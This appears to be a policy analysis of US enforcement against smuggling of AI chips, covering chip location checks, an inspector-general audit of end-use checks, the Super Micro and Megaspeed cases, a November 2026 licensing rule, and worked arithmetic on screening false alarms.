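Rewards would also bring in more tips, some of them false, and agents whom Kessler calls overburdened would have to check them. Because IMS-R's search is weak, an investigator might not notice that a new tip names the same warehouse as an old file. Paying informants would therefore add to the reasons for hiring more agents and improving the search tools.

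### Checking where the chips are

Smugglers could hide Pelanta from the software by changing its director and phone number, but a check on the chips themselves would still work.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a location verification mechanism before companies could export them. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department six months to impose the requirement. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to an unauthorized place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

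One way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies:

1. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal can travel faster than about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply takes two milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 600 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometers of Singapore. A data center in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, could pass this test. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Smugglers could only slow a reply down. A replica server might fool an inspector, but it would fail this test because it would have no key to sign the reply with.

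In Pelanta's case, chip tracking could have alerted BIS in March, when the chips stopped responding or responded too slowly. By then the servers would have left Malaysia. A good match in the records could have alerted BIS before the servers left Texas, which is one reason to want both chip tracking and record matching.

Location checks have other limits. A chip may miss a check because its owner unplugged it or the network was slow, so someone would have to investigate before accusing anyone. To do that, BIS would need to know who bought each chip and where it was supposed to be, and it would have to match the results with its license and investigation files. A location check also can't show who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company that rents computing power over the internet from a data center in Johor.

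Chip companies worry about security and lost sales. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building backdoors or "kill switches" into chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. This objection only partly applies to the method described here, because a location check doesn't need the power to switch a chip off. But the software and the secret key would still need protection, and a mistake could affect many chips.

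The concern that tracking could hurt sales has some basis. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Buyers elsewhere might also prefer chips that don't report to a server under American control.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that located chips partly by the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, so at least one major chipmaker thought the approach was practical. The software would help honest data centers track their equipment, but smugglers would have no reason to install it. The Chip Security Act would make location verification compulsory, but it too will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

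### Borrowing intelligence analysts

A smaller proposal from 2025 would have the intelligence agencies lend BIS about ten analysts, compared with the 57 positions BIS wants for generating leads and supporting prosecutions. But they would arrive with security clearances and experience searching intelligence that BIS staff may not know exists, and they could start sooner than people BIS still has to recruit.

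Intelligence analysts would probably help most with tracing the last leg of a diversion, where the waybill and the customs entry may both be false. A data vendor can sell BIS copies of those records, but an intercepted message between the buyer and the freight company might reveal where the servers went. Prosecutors often can't use such intelligence in court, so BIS's agents would still have to find evidence that prosecutors could use. The analysts would also have to work with BIS's divided systems.

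## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Supporters of better data and supporters of more agents disagree mostly about what limits BIS's enforcement. Better software should help if BIS overlooks smugglers who appear in its own records, but it will mainly add to the backlog of cases if BIS finds them and lacks the people to pursue them. Some evidence comes from a recent audit, two suspected smuggling operations and the data BIS has bought since 2018.

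### Finding leads and following them up

The most detailed evidence is the May 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, which followed end-use checks from the choice of target to the final paperwork. The audit covers checks for Russia and Belarus rather than China, and they date from fiscal 2022 and 2023, before BIS hired the data analytics company Palantir in October 2024. But BIS uses IMS-R to track checks for every country, so many of the findings probably apply to chips too.

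| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

BIS nearly tripled these checks in 2023, and the share it rated unfavorable rose from 1.1 to 7.2 percent. If BIS had been running out of suspicious buyers to visit, that share would probably have fallen. So there were likely more violators to find, although Russia's growing use of middlemen may explain some of the increase.

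Eight specialists chose the targets by searching millions of shipping records manually and with spreadsheets. One reviewed the previous 12 months of transactions, while another went back as far as five years. Most did not know about or use BIS's guide to choosing targets, and none did a risk assessment. They kept no record of their analysis, so their supervisors could not tell whether they had picked the riskiest shipments.

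Software was part of the problem. IMS-R could not import a suspicious transaction from the export systems, so specialists typed in the details. New specialists who lacked clearance for some systems worked from spreadsheets that colleagues had made for them. But telling eight people how far back to search doesn't require new software. The inspector general had asked for written procedures in 2020, and BIS agreed to produce them, but the guides it wrote explained how to enter data in IMS-R and gave little help with choosing shipments.

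BIS also lost track of suspicious buyers after finding them. It was supposed to open an investigative lead after every unfavorable check, but failed to for 7 of the 38. After an unverified check, it was supposed to put the buyer on an internal watch list within days, so that any license application from that buyer would get extra scrutiny. BIS never listed 15 of the 94 buyers, and it added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. The longest delay was 706 days.

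BIS blamed its heavy workload for the delays, which supports the case for more staff. But a fairly simple program could add a buyer to the watch list whenever a supervisor closes an unverified check. BIS told the auditors it would reprogram IMS-R to help ensure this follow-up.

The auditors found that 111 of the 157 checks they reviewed, or 71 percent, had no supporting records in IMS-R. Their sample included every unfavorable and unverified check but only 25 favorable ones, so this percentage may not hold for all 676 checks. For seven checks, the specialists could not find any documents, not even the inspector's report.

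BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus during the period and had closed only seven, too few for the auditors to judge how well it prosecutes violations. The number closed is low partly because a case generally takes four to five years. At that pace, a case that BIS opened today because of better software might not close until 2030 or 2031, although BIS could stop shipments or restrict the buyer sooner.

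The inspector general made six recommendations:

1. Write down how staff should choose, document and follow up end-use checks.
2. Train specialists and supervisors in the new procedures.
3. Study the cost of replacing manual work with automated tools.
4. Set up a systematic way to choose shipments, with red flags and trend reports.
5. Make sure supervisors confirm the follow-up before closing a check.
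6. Work out how many high-risk shipments BIS should check.

BIS rejected the auditors' recommendations for a cost study and an assessment of how many shipments to check, but accepted the others. It argued that a cost study would be redundant because work on automated tools was already underway, "pending available funding". The auditors then counted the cost study recommendation as implemented, which seems generous, since the $25 million a year that CSIS recommended for technology has no published breakdown. BIS also said an arbitrary target for the number of checks would encourage officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets such targets in its annual performance plan.

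BIS also argued that the checks were effective because almost 20 percent had ended in a rating other than favorable. Officers could not complete most of those. They found signs of a violation in 38 of the 676 checks, or 5.6 percent.

These findings are consistent with Kessler's statement that his staff have more leads than they can handle. An agent with 23 cases would gain little from another, but would benefit from knowing which case involves $100 million of AI servers. The audit therefore supports using software to rank leads more than using it to generate as many as possible. It also gives BIS reasons to fix its procedures whichever side wins the argument over money.

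### How two chip cases began

Investigators have not said whether a tip, an intelligence report, a search of shipping records or something else first led them to the Super Micro defendants. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an official credited the FBI's investigation with uncovering the scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that it co-led the case.

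As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

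The defendants allegedly staged replicas for a company audit in August 2025, then used some of them again for the Commerce Department's inspection. The largest known burst of shipments had taken place months earlier. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China in the roughly three weeks between late April and mid-May. That equals a fifth of everything Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025.

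A program could have flagged such a jump, or compared the orders with the electricity supply at Company-1's supposed data centers. Either check would have required Super Micro's sales records or delivery records from Taiwan. The signs of diversion in this case were therefore mostly in records that BIS did not routinely receive.

BIS appears to have spotted Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, on its own. The Justice and Commerce Departments said in a joint statement that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after "proactive monitoring" turned up suspicious activity (Department of Justice, 2026). This is the closest either department has come to saying that BIS found a suspected chip smuggler in its data. But they did not identify the records or say whether software had flagged the company. They were also responding to criticism of how they had handled the case, so they had a reason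 to emphasize their own initiative.

Commerce did not ask Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed until May 2025, at least four months after opening its investigation. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore had begun its own inquiry in February into possible false declarations connected to server purchases. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive.

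Accounts differ about what happened next. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce stopped its inquiry. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), the newspaper relied mostly on unnamed officials, who said Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Kessler. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and the joint statement describes a handover in which Justice took the lead after the June visit.

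Prosecutors had announced no charges by early December 2026, and Megaspeed may not have broken any law. But if the official account is right, BIS had its lead by the end of 2024, and the delay came afterward, during a dispute over who should run the investigation. A better search tool would have done little to resolve that dispute.

The two departments also said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. They did not explain how those investigations began. The cases are also a biased sample, because smugglers who leave no sign in any record are the least likely to face charges.

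### What the November 2026 rule adds

BIS will soon have more records to search. Its new rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, extends the license requirement to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. If Company-1 is in one of those Southeast Asian countries, a seller in Super Micro's position would now have to name it in a license application, along with the number of servers and their intended use. For the exempt sales to US-headquartered companies, BIS will get a report instead of an application.

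The rule also covers Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chip exporters and data centers must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Data centers that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

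The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centers networked to work as a single system count together, which should stop an operator from avoiding the rule simply by splitting its chips between two buildings.

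Smaller operations can still escape this part of the rule. If the 64 servers in the Pelanta example each contained eight H100s, they would total about 8.1 million units. Once Pelanta had a license to import them, it could rent them all to a Chinese company without needing another license under the data center provision. The provision also exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online stores and social media companies. BIS might have trouble checking from outside what a customer is running.

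The rule does not produce a record of where a server goes after delivery, either. An applicant could submit the kind of false lease that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. To detect it, BIS would have to check the lease against other records, such as company registries, old investigation files and the buyer's other applications. But the applications will arrive in CUESS, whose search tool could handle only one company at a time in 2024.

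Licensing staff will also have more to read. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and spent an average of 62 days on each. The new rule will therefore make good search tools more valuable and strengthen the case for more staff.

### What BIS has bought

BIS has already bought some of what CSIS recommended in 2022. IAPS's *BIS Supply Chain Intelligence Vendor Analysis* counts $14.9 million in contracts with nine vendors:

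| Vendor | Main purchase | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dun & Bradstreet | Company records | $7.1 million |
| Palantir | Platform for combining and analyzing data | $4.6 million |
| Sayari | Data on company ownership | $1.7 million |
| IHS Global | Trade data | $0.8 million |
| Five others | Supply chain data, investigative databases and other services | $0.7 million |

About $13.9 million of this dates from June 2023 or later. That works out at a little over $5 million a year up to January 2026, or about a fifth of the $25 million a year that CSIS wanted for technology. (CSIS's figure also included specialists and training, which these contracts mostly leave out.)

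The Palantir contract is the closest to CSIS's proposal. IAPS says the company's platform provides entity resolution, knowledge graphs and automated screening, the functions that exposed Pelanta in the invented example. The contract was worth up to $9.1 million over two years and attracted two bidders, according to OrangeSlices AI, which tracks federal contracts. IAPS puts the ceiling at $9.5 million. BIS had committed about half of the money by January 2026, nine months before the contract was due to end on October 29.

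It is unclear what difference the platform made to end-use checks. The inspector general's staff finished their fieldwork in December 2025, more than a year after the award, and still described specialists comparing data by hand. They may have relied partly on older interviews. But when BIS replied in March 2026, it said it was still working to introduce automated tools, and did not mention Palantir. The platform may have helped other parts of BIS without reaching the people who choose the checks.

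BIS's published results don't settle whether its data tools improve enforcement. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, the bureau counted 65 criminal convictions, 705 shipment detentions and 232 seizures, but did not attribute any of them to a data tool. More agents or better tips could have produced the same numbers. BIS has good reasons to keep some sources secret, but it could still publish how many alerts its software produced and how many were right.

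### Why the false alerts matter

Even an accurate screening program can overwhelm analysts with false alarms. Suppose exporters report 1,000,000 shipments in a year, and smugglers divert 200 of them. A program that catches 90 percent of the diverted shipments and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones would flag 180 diverted shipments and 9,998 honest ones. Only about 1.8 percent of its alerts would be real diversions.

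If each alert takes four hours to review, the year's alerts would take about 40,700 hours, or the full-time work of 20 analysts. If BIS had time for only 500 alerts and chose them at random, it would find about nine diverted shipments.

Ranking the alerts by risk could make the same program far more useful. If the 500 alerts with the highest risk scores included 100 of the 180 real diversions, the analysts would find 100 instead of nine in the same number of hours. They would not reach the other 80, so the benefit depends on how good the scores are.

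BIS could also search only the shipments labelled as AI servers. Suppose 10,000 of the million shipments have that label, and all 200 diversions are among them. The program would still catch 180 diversions but produce only 98 false alerts. One analyst could review all 278 alerts in about seven months. However, if smugglers had labelled 50 of the diverted shipments as something else, the narrower search would miss them.

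| What analysts review | Diversions found | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Diversions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert from all shipments | 180 | 9,998 | 1.8% | 20 |
| The 500 highest-ranked alerts | 100 | 400 | 20% | 100 |
| Alerts on AI servers only | 180 | 98 | 65% | 20 |
| AI servers only, with 50 diversions mislabelled | 135 | 98 | 58% | 65 |

These numbers are invented, but they can be roughly compared with those in the inspector general's audit. In 2022 and 2023, 5.6 percent of the targets that BIS's specialists picked by hand led to an unfavorable rating. If BIS instead sent inspectors to buyers picked at random from the unranked alerts, it might find fewer violators per visit. It could do much better if it ranked the alerts or limited the search to AI servers. The result depends on the program's real error rates, and BIS has published none.
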